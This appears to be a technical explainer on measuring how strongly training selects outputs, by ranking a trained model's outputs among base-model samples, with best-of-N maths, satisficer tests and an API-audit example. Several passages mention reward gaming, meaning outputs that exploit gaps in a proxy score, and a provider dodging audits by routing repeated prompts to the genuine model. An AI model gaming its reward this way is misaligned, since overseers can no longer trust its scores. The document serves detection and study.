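# Estimating Where a Trained Model's Output Ranks Among Samples From Its Base Model

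## What ranking an output against base-model samples means

A language model first learns to continue text. Later training stages, many of which use reinforcement learning (training in which a program scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely), change which outputs it tends to give. Ranking an output against base-model samples measures how strongly a later stage selected for high scores. A researcher takes an output from the model after that stage, draws many outputs from the model before that stage, scores them all with the same function, and finds where the first output ranks.

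Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue, written for a ten-year-old. The researcher draws 99 answers from the earlier model and one from the later model. A reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores all 100 answers. The later model's answer scores 7.3. Of the other 99, 94 score lower and five score higher, so its rank is 94/99, or about 0.95.

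The *base model* is the earlier model, before the training under study. It need not be a raw text predictor. If the question is what the last round of reinforcement learning did, the base model is the model that went into that round. The later model is the *trained policy*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each situation (here, each prompt) a probability distribution over actions (here, outputs). The *score* is any function, such as a reward model or a count of passed software tests, that gives an output a number, with higher meaning better by the chosen standard. The 99 answers are the *reference samples*, and m is their number.

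The *percentile* of an output is the probability that a fresh base-model output on the same prompt scores no higher. The *rank*, the share of the m reference samples that the output beats, is an estimate of the percentile. The *tail probability* is one minus the percentile, or the chance that a base sample scores higher; here we estimate it as 5/99, about one in twenty. *Bits of selection* are the base-two logarithm of one over the tail probability, about 4.3 in this case, and each further bit halves the share of base outputs that would score higher. These measures depend on the scores, not on how probable the text itself was, so a stock answer that the base model gives a third of the time and an odd one that it would give once in a billion draws have the same percentile if their scores are equal.

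People want this rank because of a disagreement about what training produces. Some arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous start from a *maximizer*, a policy that takes the highest-scoring option it can find. According to these arguments, designers reward a stand-in for their preferences because they cannot write down everything they care about. The stand-in mostly agrees with their real preferences on ordinary outputs, but it may not on the highest-scoring ones, where outputs that exploit its gaps are concentrated. A maximizer would choose from those. Others hold that training tends to produce something nearer a *satisficer*, a policy that takes any option above some threshold without seeking a higher score. A rank is evidence about this disagreement, though only for the score and prompts measured. If a trained policy's answers mostly score at a level the base model already reached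 once in twenty tries, they are not the unprecedented extremes that the first argument needs, whereas answers at a one-in-a-billion level might be.

### Yudkowsky's measure

The idea predates language models of this kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* (27 October 2008) proposed a way to measure how powerfully a mind, or any other process, steers the world toward what it prefers. The method needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure of the outcome space, which can be a simple count if the space is finite. In that case, Yudkowsky counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved and divides by the total number of outcomes. Because these fractions quickly become very small, he takes the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal, which gives optimization power in bits.

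With eight equally likely outcomes, achieving the second best counts as 2 bits, because two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least as good. In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong (2012) quoted a larger example from the Less Wrong wiki, in which a solution that a random search would need a million tries to match has log2(1,000,000) = 19.9 bits.

Yudkowsky counted the achieved outcome along with the better ones, whereas the tail probability defined above counts only outcomes that score higher. This makes no difference when scores are fine-grained enough to rule out ties, but it matters for a list of eight outcomes. The best of the eight has 3 bits by Yudkowsky's count, but its tail probability as defined above is zero, which gives infinitely many bits. The same problem arises whenever a trained policy's output scores higher than all its reference samples. A common fix is to count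 the output as one of the reference samples, which in the sky example changes 5/99 to 6/100 and 4.3 bits to 4.1.

Bits measure how hard an outcome is to reach by chance, which can differ greatly from how good it is. Armstrong pointed out that a solution ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. A commenter on his post gave an example in which half of all solutions to a problem are worth at least 0.99 out of 1. One bit of selection is then enough to find one of them, and the next hundred bits can add at most 0.01 to its value.

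MacDermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, looked for a measure that accounts for how much better one outcome is than another, so that a second-best outcome nearly as good as the best would count for more than one barely better than the worst. But a utility function has no fixed zero or unit, so multiplying it by ten or adding a constant leaves the preferences it describes unchanged. MacDermott tried measuring utilities from the worst outcome upward, but found that adding one terrible outcome with probability zero could make the measure arbitrarily low. The post leaves the problem unsolved. Ranks avoid the problem by ignoring the size of the differences, which loses information that may matter. One commenter on the post suspected that real systems do not always pick the best option but favour better options more strongly, in which case the scale of the scores affects what they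 do.

### Replacing the count with a base model

Yudkowsky's count doesn't work for text. A hundred-token answer (a token is a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is one of 50,000^100 strings, so the best string would score about 1,560 bits. Nearly all the strings are gibberish, so any readable answer would score hundreds of bits, whether it came from the base model or the trained policy. Nobody could compute the score either.

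MacDermott's post replaces the uniform count with a default distribution, meaning one's beliefs about the outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. The fraction then becomes the default probability of doing at least as well. A base model is a default distribution that anyone with access can sample. The count becomes a noisy estimate from a finite sample, so 99 reference samples are too few to establish a tail probability much below one in a hundred, and confirming 19.9 bits directly would take millions. Zero selection now means no more selection than the base model already had, rather than random letters, so the figure excludes everything the first stage of training put in, such as grammar, facts and a sense of what an answer looks like.

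Yudkowsky anticipated this second change in his post. He observed that people give no credit for obvious solutions, because they think of those without noticeable effort. They presume a base level of intelligence and measure only the improbability of solutions that would have taken them some work. He offered this partly to explain why people underrate progress in AI. Researchers who use a base model as the reference make the same presumption deliberately.

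Measuring an outcome is also different from measuring the system that produced it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a puzzle solver that sometimes reaches the best of eight states and sometimes the second best, with three runs yielding 2, 2 and 3 bits. Adding these up makes the solver look stronger the more often it runs, and any single run may be lucky or unlucky. The commenter proposed using the expected number of bits over what the solver tends to do, and MacDermott similarly defines the optimization power of an action as an average over the outcomes it may lead to. A trained policy likewise has a distribution over outputs, and the answer that scored 7.3 is one draw from it.

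### Effort, and the choice of a reference

Commenters objected early on that the measure leaves out how much work went into the result. One noted under the 2008 post that it doesn't refer to the number of trials. Another, Toby, compared two tasks that each ask for ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same, and in the second, they must play as a nice-sounding song. Only two strings solve the first task, while a vast number solve the second, so the first scores far higher even though a few lines of code can solve it. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because Toby had already found the short program, and that someone guessing at random against a black-box tester would find it the harder of the two. He argued that human impressiveness is a more complicated notion that one should build on top of the simple measure.

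A critic commenting under Armstrong's post objected that exhaustive search with unlimited resources gets the highest possible score. The reply was to score the whole system, including its hardware, power supply and available time. A machine that faces destruction in a year and spends that year on exhaustive search achieves nothing, so it scores low.

Yudkowsky accounted for resources separately, a day after posting *Measuring Optimization Power*. According to the Less Wrong rerun's summary of *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, speaking of intelligence requires dividing optimization power by the resources spent or by the optimization that earlier went into the system. This division is still awkward. Richard Kennaway, commenting on MinibearRex's 2012 rerun of *Measuring Optimization Power*, asked whether the unit should be bits per second, then remarked that speeding up a desk calculator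 a billionfold does not make it intelligent.

An output's rank among base-model samples does not show how the output was produced. Someone who draws a thousand answers from the base model and keeps the best may get the same rank as a policy trained to write such an answer on the first attempt. This limitation hardly matters if the concern is extreme outputs. It matters a good deal if the question is whether training has built something like search into the model, because the rank alone is not enough to answer it.

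The other, more fundamental objection is that someone has to choose the "prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities", on which Yudkowsky's improbability depends. A commenter on the original post pointed out that search spaces are often unbounded, and that enlarging them may not make a problem any harder. Compressing the human genome is probably no more difficult if one searches all programs under ten gigabytes instead of all programs under one gigabyte, yet the bits of optimization go up. Altair's 2023 *Draft*, an unfinished introduction to optimization, gives the example of a rocket bringing samples back from another planet. Its arrival could be compared with a uniform chance of being anywhere between the two planets, or only with the orbits that its fuel allows. The more one assumes, the less surprising the landing becomes. Altair accepts that there is not always an objective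 answer, but a commenter on MacDermott's post thought that finding the right default distribution was basically the entire problem.

The reply in that thread was to run an experiment. If an untouched messy room would turn up tidy with probability 1/2048, a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits. Anyone uneasy about probabilities of things that did not happen can set up the messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and record what happens each time.

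Sampling the base model corresponds to the run without the robot, so the objection has less force here than it had against Yudkowsky's general measure. But researchers still have to choose which earlier version of the model to use and how to sample from it. If they choose a raw text predictor that often responds to a question by writing more questions, nearly any direct answer will rank near the top, and the bits will mostly reflect that the trained policy has learned to answer at all. The version from just before the last round of training might give a far smaller number for the same output. Both numbers are correct, but neither means much unless researchers name the base model with it.

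### Why base-model outputs have evenly spread percentiles

If a base model's output scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero, then the percentile of one of its outputs within its own distribution is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. To see this, let F(t) be the probability that a base-model output scores t or less, so that an output with score S has percentile F(S). For any u between 0 and 1, let t be the highest score at which F(t) = u. Then F(S) is at most u exactly when S is at most t, which happens with probability F(t) = u.

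1. F(S) ≤ u exactly when S ≤ t, since F never falls as the score rises and is above u for every score beyond t.
2. Hence the probability that F(S) ≤ u equals the probability that S ≤ t.
3. That probability is F(t), which is u.

A quantity that falls at or below u with probability u, for every u between 0 and 1, is uniformly distributed. This result doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution, which can be lopsided or have two humps. Researchers can pool percentiles across prompts, even if one prompt's scores fall between 0 and 1 and another's are in the hundreds, because without selection the percentiles all follow the same uniform distribution. Different kinds of selection change that distribution in different ways.

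A similar result holds exactly for ranks computed from finitely many samples. If the output under test also came from the base model, all hundred answers in the sky example would be independent draws from one distribution. Every place in the order would then be equally likely, so the output would beat exactly k of the other 99 with probability 1/100, for each k from 0 to 99. Even without training, it would beat 94 or more of them 6 times in 100. A single answer at rank 0.95 is therefore weak evidence, and the method depends on collecting many answers.

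Uniformity also sets the baseline in bits. Altair notes that a state at the 50th percentile has one bit and a state at the 75th has two, so a randomly chosen state has about one bit "by default". One bit is the median for base-model outputs, but their mean is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, so a trained policy that averages 1.44 bits has shown no selection.

Tied scores keep the base model's own outputs from spreading evenly across percentiles, and ties are common because many scores are coarse. For example, if a score is only pass or fail and the base model passes 30% of the time, a passing output has percentile 1, because no base output scores higher, and a failing one has percentile 0.7. Every base output is then at 0.7 or above, which would look like strong selection to someone expecting an even spread. The rank errs in the other direction, because a passing output scores higher than only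 about 70% of base outputs and a failing one scores higher than none. Breaking ties at random, so that each output takes a random place among the reference samples with the same score, restores the even spread.

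## The rank patterns that different kinds of selection produce

Without selection, a trained policy's percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is 1 everywhere. The area under the density curve over an interval is the share of outputs that land there. Selection for high scores raises the curve near 1 and lowers it near 0, and its shape depends on the kind of selection. The formulas below are for the true percentile, u, which a rank among finitely many reference samples estimates with some error.

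### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. Each of the N has a percentile that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the winner's percentile is the largest of them. The largest is at most u only if all N are, which happens with probability u^N. The density is the rate at which u^N rises:

density of u = N·u^(N−1)

This is the Beta(N, 1) distribution. It is flat at N = 1, and at N = 9 its density is 9 at the top and 0.035 at the median. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the same density for language models.

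Under best-of-N, the mean of u is N/(N+1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain this without calculus in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Suppose we draw N+1 outputs from the base model and best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of the first N. Each of the N+1 outputs is equally likely to score highest, so the last one outscores the pick with probability 1/(N+1). The mean percentile is therefore also the policy's win rate against a fresh output from the base model.

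Another common summary is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here just "divergence". For each output that a policy gives, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes it than the base model does, then average over the policy's outputs. Best-of-N makes an output at percentile u exactly N·u^(N−1) times as likely, so the divergence is log N plus N−1 times the average of log u. That average is −1/N under Beta(N, 1), which gives

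divergence = log N − (N−1)/N

With natural logarithms, the KL divergence of the rank distribution from uniform is 0.193 for best-of-2, 1.204 for best-of-8 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Best-of-N averages (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/ln 2 bits of selection, which is 1.44 for an unselected output (N = 1) and 10.8 for N = 1,000.

Two models can have identical ranks and write very different text, because a change that doesn't affect the score doesn't affect the percentile u. A divergence computed from percentiles is therefore only a lower bound on the divergence between the models. For best-of-N, the two divergences are equal because only the score determines which output is selected.

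### Training with a penalty on divergence

Reinforcement learning usually doesn't work by drawing N outputs and discarding all but one. In a common form, the trainer maximizes

average score − β × divergence from the base model

where a small β lets the policy move a long way. Suppose that the score is the percentile itself. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, train language models on this objective, estimating percentiles from base-model outputs on the same prompt.

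The best possible policy multiplies the base model's probability for each output by exp(u/β)/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, call this the tilted policy. For any policy at all, the objective works out to β log Z minus β times that policy's divergence from the tilted one. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree, so nothing beats the tilted policy. Because u is uniform under the base model, Z is the average of exp(u/β) over the interval from 0 to 1, or β(exp(1/β) − 1). Hence

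density of u = exp(u/β) / [β(exp(1/β) − 1)]

At β = 0.1, which Matrenok and colleagues give as the upper end of the useful range, the density is 10 at the top and falls by a factor of e each time u drops by 0.1. The mean of u is 0.900.

This is close to best-of-N, and *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) shows why. The best-of-N density N·u^(N−1) equals N·exp((N−1) log u), so best-of-N is also an exponential tilt, with log u in place of u. Near u = 1, log u is almost equal to u − 1, so matching the exponents gives N − 1 = 1/β, or N = 1/β + 1, which is 11 at β = 0.1.

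But best-of-11 has a mean of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for the tilted policy. Away from the top, log u falls faster than u − 1, so best-of-11 gives fewer poor outputs. It lands below the median 0.05% of the time, against 0.67% for the tilted policy. Matching the means instead gives N = 9. A difference of two hardly matters when N is in the hundreds, but it is noticeable here, so I would not read much into a claim that β = 0.1 is equivalent to best-of-11.

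The tilted policy has the highest possible win rate for a given divergence. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derives this and finds best-of-n "essentially the same" as the optimum. Reaching a mean percentile of 0.9 takes a divergence of 1.308 under best-of-9 and 1.303 under the tilted policy. The two are so similar that it would take about 300 outputs to get 20-to-1 evidence for the right one from percentiles alone.

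Other selection rules also produce distributions close to the tilted policy's. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) proposes keeping the best of a random number of samples, equal to one plus a Poisson variable. At equal means, this rule's divergence exceeds the tilted policy's by at most 0.007. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a rule that picks one of n draws at random, with higher-scoring draws more likely to be picked. This rule's distribution approaches the tilted policy's as n grows.

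The best-of-N law is exact, but the exponential law describes an ideal optimum that actual training can fall well short of. In an experiment in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of better and worse answers achieved about half the gain that an ideal tilt gives at the same divergence, as measured by a separate reward model. The divergences were small, around 0.04, and the experiment reweighted 32 fixed candidates per prompt instead of drawing fresh answers.

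A bigger complication is that most reinforcement learning rewards the raw score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) compares penalized training, which multiplies an output's probability by an exponential of its score, with best-of-N, which multiplies it by a power of its percentile. With raw scores, the rank pattern depends on the distribution of the base model's scores. If that distribution is normal, the exponential weighting shifts it upward without changing its width. A shift of 1.81 standard deviations brings the mean percentile to 0.9, but 30% of the outputs then fall in the base model's top 1%, compared with 8.6% under best-of-9.

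### Equivalent N

A 2012 comment on Less Wrong proposed using the best-of-N law to infer how likely each value of N is from an observed choice, assuming that the choice was the best of N randomly generated options. The commenter used the Beta(N, 1) density as the likelihood, noted that N need not be a whole number, and suggested reporting the most likely value along with its precision.

For n percentiles u₁, …, uₙ, the log-likelihood is n log N + (N−1) Σ log uᵢ. Setting its slope to zero gives

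N̂ = n / Σ(−log uᵢ)

Under best-of-N, each −log u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/N, so the equivalent N is estimated as one over the average of the n values of −log u. The estimate has a standard error of about N/√n and is too high on average by a factor of n/(n−1), which matters only for small n.

With percentiles of 0.95, 0.80, 0.99, 0.70 and 0.92, the values of −log u sum to 0.725, so N̂ = 5/0.725 = 6.9. The 0.95 alone would give N̂ = 19.5, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 72. That interval includes 1, so the output could easily have come from the base model.

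Low percentiles dominate the sum. Suppose a policy performs like best-of-100 on 95 prompts out of 100 and like the unselected base model on the other five. The 95 prompts contribute about 0.95 to the sum and the five contribute about 5, so N̂ comes out near 17, which describes neither group. Researchers should plot the percentiles before they quote an equivalent N, because the plot would reveal the mixture.

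An equivalent N of 1,000 does not mean that 1,000 samples were drawn. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that best-of-n only returns outputs sampled from the base model, while weight updates can make an extremely unlikely behaviour accessible in practice.

The 2012 comment also warned about stacking. If optimizer B is roughly like best-of-N from A's outputs, and C is roughly like best-of-M from B's, then C need not be much like best-of-NM from A's. When both steps are exactly best-of and use the same score, the numbers do multiply, because the largest of M values that each follow u^N follows u^(NM). Small departures from that ideal break the rule:

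- Let B pick at random from the top fifth of A's outputs. Its equivalent N is 9.3. If C keeps the best of nine draws from B, multiplication predicts 84, but the equivalent N is about 49.
- Let B be the tilted policy at β = 0.1, with an equivalent N of 8.8. Train again with the same penalty, now measured from B, and keep the original percentiles as the score. The exponents add, so the density is proportional to exp(20u) and the equivalent N is about 19, not 78.

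### A maximizer and a satisficer with the same mean

As N grows, best-of-N pushes every percentile toward 1, which is the pattern of an unlimited maximizer. At N = 9 it is still a maximizer, because it takes the best option it has found, but its search is short. Beirami and colleagues analyse "rewind-and-repeat", a satisficing rule that draws outputs one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a threshold.

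If the threshold is at percentile t, the rule never outputs a sample below t and keeps the base model's proportions above it. The rank density is constant at 1/(1−t) between t and 1, with mean (1+t)/2 and divergence log(1/(1−t)). With t = 0.8, the mean is 0.9, the same as for best-of-9, and the rule needs five draws on average.

The flat top is an extra assumption, because a satisficer might take whichever acceptable output is easiest to write, and its percentiles could then bunch just above the threshold. Choosing among the top options in proportion to their base probability is called quantilization, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines separately from satisficing. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), its appeal is that an agent picking a random good-enough action is unlikely to choose an extreme one.

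The table compares patterns tuned to a mean of 0.9, with the unselected base model for reference.

| Pattern | Mean | Divergence | Share below 0.8 | Share above 0.99 | Equivalent N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.5 | 0 | 80% | 1% | 1 |
| Best-of-9 | 0.9 | 1.31 | 13.4% | 8.6% | 9 |
| Tilt on the percentile, β = 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.30 | 13.5% | 9.5% | 8.8 |
| Flat above 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.61 | 0% | 5% | 9.3 |
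| Tilt on a normally distributed raw score | 0.9 | 1.64 | 16.6% | 30% | 7.8 |

Best-of-9 and the satisficer have the same mean and equivalent N, but their rank distributions have different shapes. A best-of-9 output falls below the 80th percentile when all nine draws do, which has probability 0.8^9, or 13.4%. The chance that 21 independent best-of-9 outputs all land above the 80th percentile is 0.866^21, or 4.9%, so that result would reject best-of-9 at the 5% level. With 20 outputs, the chance is 5.6%, which is too high to reject it. A single output whose true rank is below the 80th percentile rules out the satisficer, and best-of-9 produces one every seven or eight outputs on average.

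The test assumes only that a satisficer never picks an output below its threshold, so it also works if the density above the threshold isn't flat. But the researcher must choose the threshold before looking at the data, because a threshold set just under the lowest observed percentile would make any sample look like a satisficer's.

Twenty-one outputs suffice for every N from 7 upward. When a satisficer has the same mean as best-of-N, its threshold is (N−1)/(N+1), and the probability that a best-of-N output falls below that threshold approaches e^(−2), or 13.5%, as N grows. Each percentile becomes harder to measure, however, because the threshold moves closer to 1, reaching 0.98 at N = 99.

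The satisficer and best-of-9 differ less in how much they favor extreme outputs than their names suggest. If the base model's highest-scoring output appears once in a million draws, the satisficer makes it five times as likely and best-of-9 makes it nine times as likely. When the two kinds of policy have the same mean percentile, these multipliers always differ by less than a factor of two. Training on the raw, normally distributed score to the same mean percentile of 0.9 makes outputs at the one-in-a-million level about a thousand times as likely. A mean percentile of 0.9 is therefore poor evidence about the far tail, whatever the policy is called.

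### When many outputs share the top score

All of this assumes that scores don't tie. On the earlier pass/fail score, which the base model passes 30% of the time, best-of-N fails only if all N draws fail, which has probability 0.7^N. At N = 20 that is about one in 1,250. If a policy passes on all 50 prompts, we can rule out N of 7 or less at the 5% level, but we can't rule out any larger N, even a million.

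On a pass/fail score, breaking ties at random cannot separate better passing outputs from worse ones. If 30% of the base model's samples pass, each passing output gets a random rank between 0.7 and 1, so a large N gives a flat density on that interval. A satisficer with its threshold at 0.7 produces the same pattern. The maximizer and the satisficer coincide here because no output can score higher than a pass.

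The divergence saturates too. Beirami and colleagues proved that log N − (N−1)/N, which researchers had often treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. Their simplest example has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The win rate, with ties counted as half, levels off at 0.75.

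*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* reports a more extreme case from real ratings, in which 85% to 89% of items in some pools shared the top score. In those pools, selection on that score cannot raise the divergence above log(1/0.85), about 0.16, which is less than best-of-2 produces when there are no ties.

Ties can occur even with a fine-grained score, because the base model may produce the same output more than once. Beirami and colleagues tested prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers have most of the probability, and found the formula loose even for n around 20. They also show that if no single output has probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For best-of-100 from a model that gives no answer with probability above one in a million, this bound is about 0.02, which is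 negligible.

Saturation can also be temporary. In another of their examples, there are five possible outputs, and the best has probability one in ten thousand. The divergence levels off early and climbs again only when n nears 10,000, because the search then starts to find the rare output. Best-of-30 and best-of-300 look nearly identical here because they return the rare output only 0.3% and 3% of the time.

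### Measures that use the size of the score

A rank measure counts the step from the 99.9th percentile to the 99.9999th as a thousandfold increase in N, however much the score changes. If base scores follow a normal curve, that step raises the score by 1.66 standard deviations. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that with such light tails the best of N scores grows only like the square root of log N. It also considers a score equal to a bounded true reward plus normally distributed error. For large N, squaring the number of samples shrinks the remaining shortfall in true reward by a factor of only about 1.4. A huge equivalent N may therefore correspond to a modest improvement, which a measure based on the scores would show.

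The 2012 comment considered such a measure, a number λ for which the odds of choosing option A over option B are proportional to exp(λ × the difference in their utilities). This is the raw-score tilt with λ in place of 1/β, so λ fits ordinary penalized training better than an equivalent N does. It also distinguishes a policy that barely prefers the best option from one that strongly prefers it because the utility gap is large.

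Doubling every score halves λ, so values of λ from different reward models can't be compared. Dividing scores by the base model's standard deviation removes this dependence on units, but a few outliers can then change the result a lot. If the scores have heavy tails, λ may not exist, as the comment noted, because the weighted probabilities no longer have a finite sum. For exponentially distributed scores with mean 1, this already happens at λ = 1.

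Even when the total is finite, it is hard to estimate because rare high scores dominate it. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that for standard normal rewards at β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate would take roughly 10^40 samples. They avoid the problem by replacing the score with its percentile, for which the total is known exactly. The 2012 comment had suggested the same fix, weighting options by the exponential of their cumulative probability.

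## Running a rank test, with an audit of commercial model services as the example

The patterns described so far are in true percentiles, which nobody can observe. A researcher only has ranks among a finite number of reference samples, and has to judge whether the base model could plausibly have produced those ranks. The test has six steps.

1. Choose the score, the prompts, the number of reference samples m and the test statistic, and write them down before looking at any outputs.
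2. On each of n prompts, draw one output from the trained policy.
3. On the same prompt, draw m reference samples from the base model, with the same temperature (the setting that controls how often a model departs from its likeliest next token), length limit and system prompt (instructions that an operator places before the user's message).
4. Score all m + 1 outputs and compute the rank of the policy's output, breaking ties at random.
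5. Pool the n ranks.
6. Test whether the pooled ranks are consistent with an even spread between 0 and 1.

Step 1 guards against picking a score because it gives a striking result. If a researcher tries 20 unrelated scores at the 5% level on a policy that training left unchanged, at least one test will reject the null hypothesis 64% of the time.

Drawing one output and a fresh reference set for each prompt keeps the n ranks independent. If two outputs are ranked against the same 100 samples, their ranks are correlated because both depend on which samples were drawn. The two models' generation settings have to match because any difference in how they generate text can change the ranks. The test therefore treats the same weights sampled at two temperatures as two different models.

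### Randomized ranks

Let a be the number of reference samples that score lower than the policy's output, t the number that tie with it, and U a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compute the rank as

r = (a + U·t) / m

which gives the output a random place among the samples it ties with. If 30 of 100 reference samples pass on the earlier pass/fail score, a passing output has a = 70 and t = 30, and a failing one has a = 0 and t = 70. Without U, their ranks would be exactly 0.7 and 0, and a test that expects an even spread would reject the base model against itself.

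When no scores tie, this formula reduces to a/m, which takes only m + 1 separate values. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, reran the test with a small correction:

r = (a + U·(t + 1)) / (m + 1)

Without selection, this version is exactly uniform for every m. If there are no ties, a is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m, so a + U is uniform between 0 and m + 1. The correction hardly matters with 100 reference samples and 100 prompts. But with 10 reference samples and 1,000 prompts, a test on a/m would detect the gaps between its possible values and nearly always reject the hypothesis that two identical models are the same.

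### The p-value for a single prompt

Sometimes the question is about one particular output. If b reference samples score at least as high as it does, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

An unselected output is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks, so the chance that b or fewer reference samples do at least as well is at most (b + 1)/(m + 1). In the sky example, this gives p = 6/100.

The added 1 counts the output itself, so p can never be zero. Using b/m instead would give zero whenever the output beat every reference sample, even though an unselected output does that about once in 100 tries when m = 99. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), which limits what a search over prompts can establish. If a researcher picks the most striking of 1,000 outputs and corrects for the search by dividing the 5% level by 1,000, that output cannot be significant with fewer than 19,999 reference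 samples for its prompt.

Ties count against the output in this formula. On the pass/fail score, a passing output gets a p-value of about 0.3 however good it is, because about 30% of the reference samples also pass.

### Choosing a statistic for the pooled ranks

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap, over all x between 0 and 1, between x and the share of ranks at or below x. The Cramér–von Mises test adds up squared gaps instead. With the ranks sorted from r₍₁₎, the smallest, to r₍ₙ₎, the largest, its statistic is

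ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ ]²

where the sum runs over i from 1 to n. If n ranks were spread as evenly as possible, the i-th smallest would sit at (2i − 1)/(2n), so the statistic measures how far the ranks are from those positions. It averages 1/6 when the ranks are truly uniform, and the test rejects at the 5% level when it exceeds about 0.46.

Both tests can detect any departure from uniformity, including one unrelated to high scores. They may reject uniformity because the ranks are too low, too concentrated in the middle, or too sparse there.

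Two other tests look only for an upward shift. One uses the mean rank r̄. An even spread has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12, so

z = (r̄ − 1/2) · √(12n)

is approximately standard normal without selection, and the test rejects at the 5% level when z exceeds 1.645. Since the mean percentile is also the policy's win rate against a fresh base output, this tests whether the policy wins more than half the time. The other counts ranks above a high cutoff, such as 0.99, and compares the count with the binomial distribution that an even spread implies.

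The five percentiles from the equivalent-N example (0.95, 0.80, 0.99, 0.70 and 0.92) give ω² = 0.87, well over the threshold. Their mean is 0.872, and the chance that five ranks drawn uniformly at random have a mean at least that high is about 0.0009.

The choice of statistic matters more when the evidence is weaker. The table below is for 100 prompts and assumes the percentiles are known exactly. The mean-rank test uses the 5% level, and the counting test rejects when at least four ranks exceed 0.99.

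| True pattern | Mean-rank test rejects | Counting test rejects | Average ω² (rejects above 0.46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5% | 2% | 0.17 |
| Small shift everywhere (equivalent N of 1.25) | 61% | 4% | 0.53 |
| 5% of outputs in the top 1%, the rest unselected | 23% | 85% | 0.26 |
| Ranks crowded toward the middle, as in Beta(2, 2) | 2% | 0% | 0.60 |

The counting test would usually detect a policy that games the score on one prompt in twenty, while the Cramér–von Mises and mean-rank tests would usually miss it. The counting test is almost useless for detecting a mild shift across all prompts. Only the Cramér–von Mises test detects ranks crowding toward the middle, which is a real difference between the models but not a sign of selection for high scores.

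Tests that look for any departure from uniformity also differ in power. *Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics* (2026) simulated three such tests by Zhang on values concentrated near the middle. For Beta(4, 4) values, one test rejected uniformity 36% of the time and another 7%. For the milder Beta(2, 2), two of the three rejected it about 3% of the time, less often than they do for perfectly uniform data.

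A researcher who knows which pattern to expect can derive the best test statistic from theory. For outputs that follow the exponential tilt on the percentile, the likelihood depends on the percentiles only through their sum, so no test with the same false-alarm rate detects the tilt more often than the mean-rank test. For best-of-N, the likelihood depends on the sum of −log u, the same sum that estimates the equivalent N, and the best test rejects when that sum is unusually small. The corrected rank formula also keeps this sum finite, whereas a/m gives rank zero to any output that loses to every reference sample, which makes −log u infinite.

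### Auditing a model service

The closest published implementation of this procedure has a different purpose. Many companies sell access to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, through an API (an interface that takes a prompt and returns text). A provider can save money by quantizing the model (storing its weights at lower numerical precision) or by substituting a cheaper one, and the customer sees only the text.

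Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a statistical test of whether text from the service and text from a trusted copy of the model have the same distribution. Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which adds the average similarity between texts within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between texts from different sets. They found that a simple measure of similarity worked best, the number of positions at which two texts have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of rejecting when a difference exists) of 77.4% against a range of altered models. In the summer of 2024 they audited 31 commercial services offering Llama models and flagged 11, at less than a dollar per audit.

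Zhu and colleagues worried that a dishonest provider could recognise the same unusual prompt sent ten times and route it to the genuine model. Their test therefore sends each prompt to the service once and takes its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The auditor then runs the trusted copy locally, sampling 100 answers to each prompt. An audit uses 100 prompts, so it needs 100 calls to the service and 10,000 local generations. In this report's terms, the trusted copy corresponds to the base model and the service to the trained policy.

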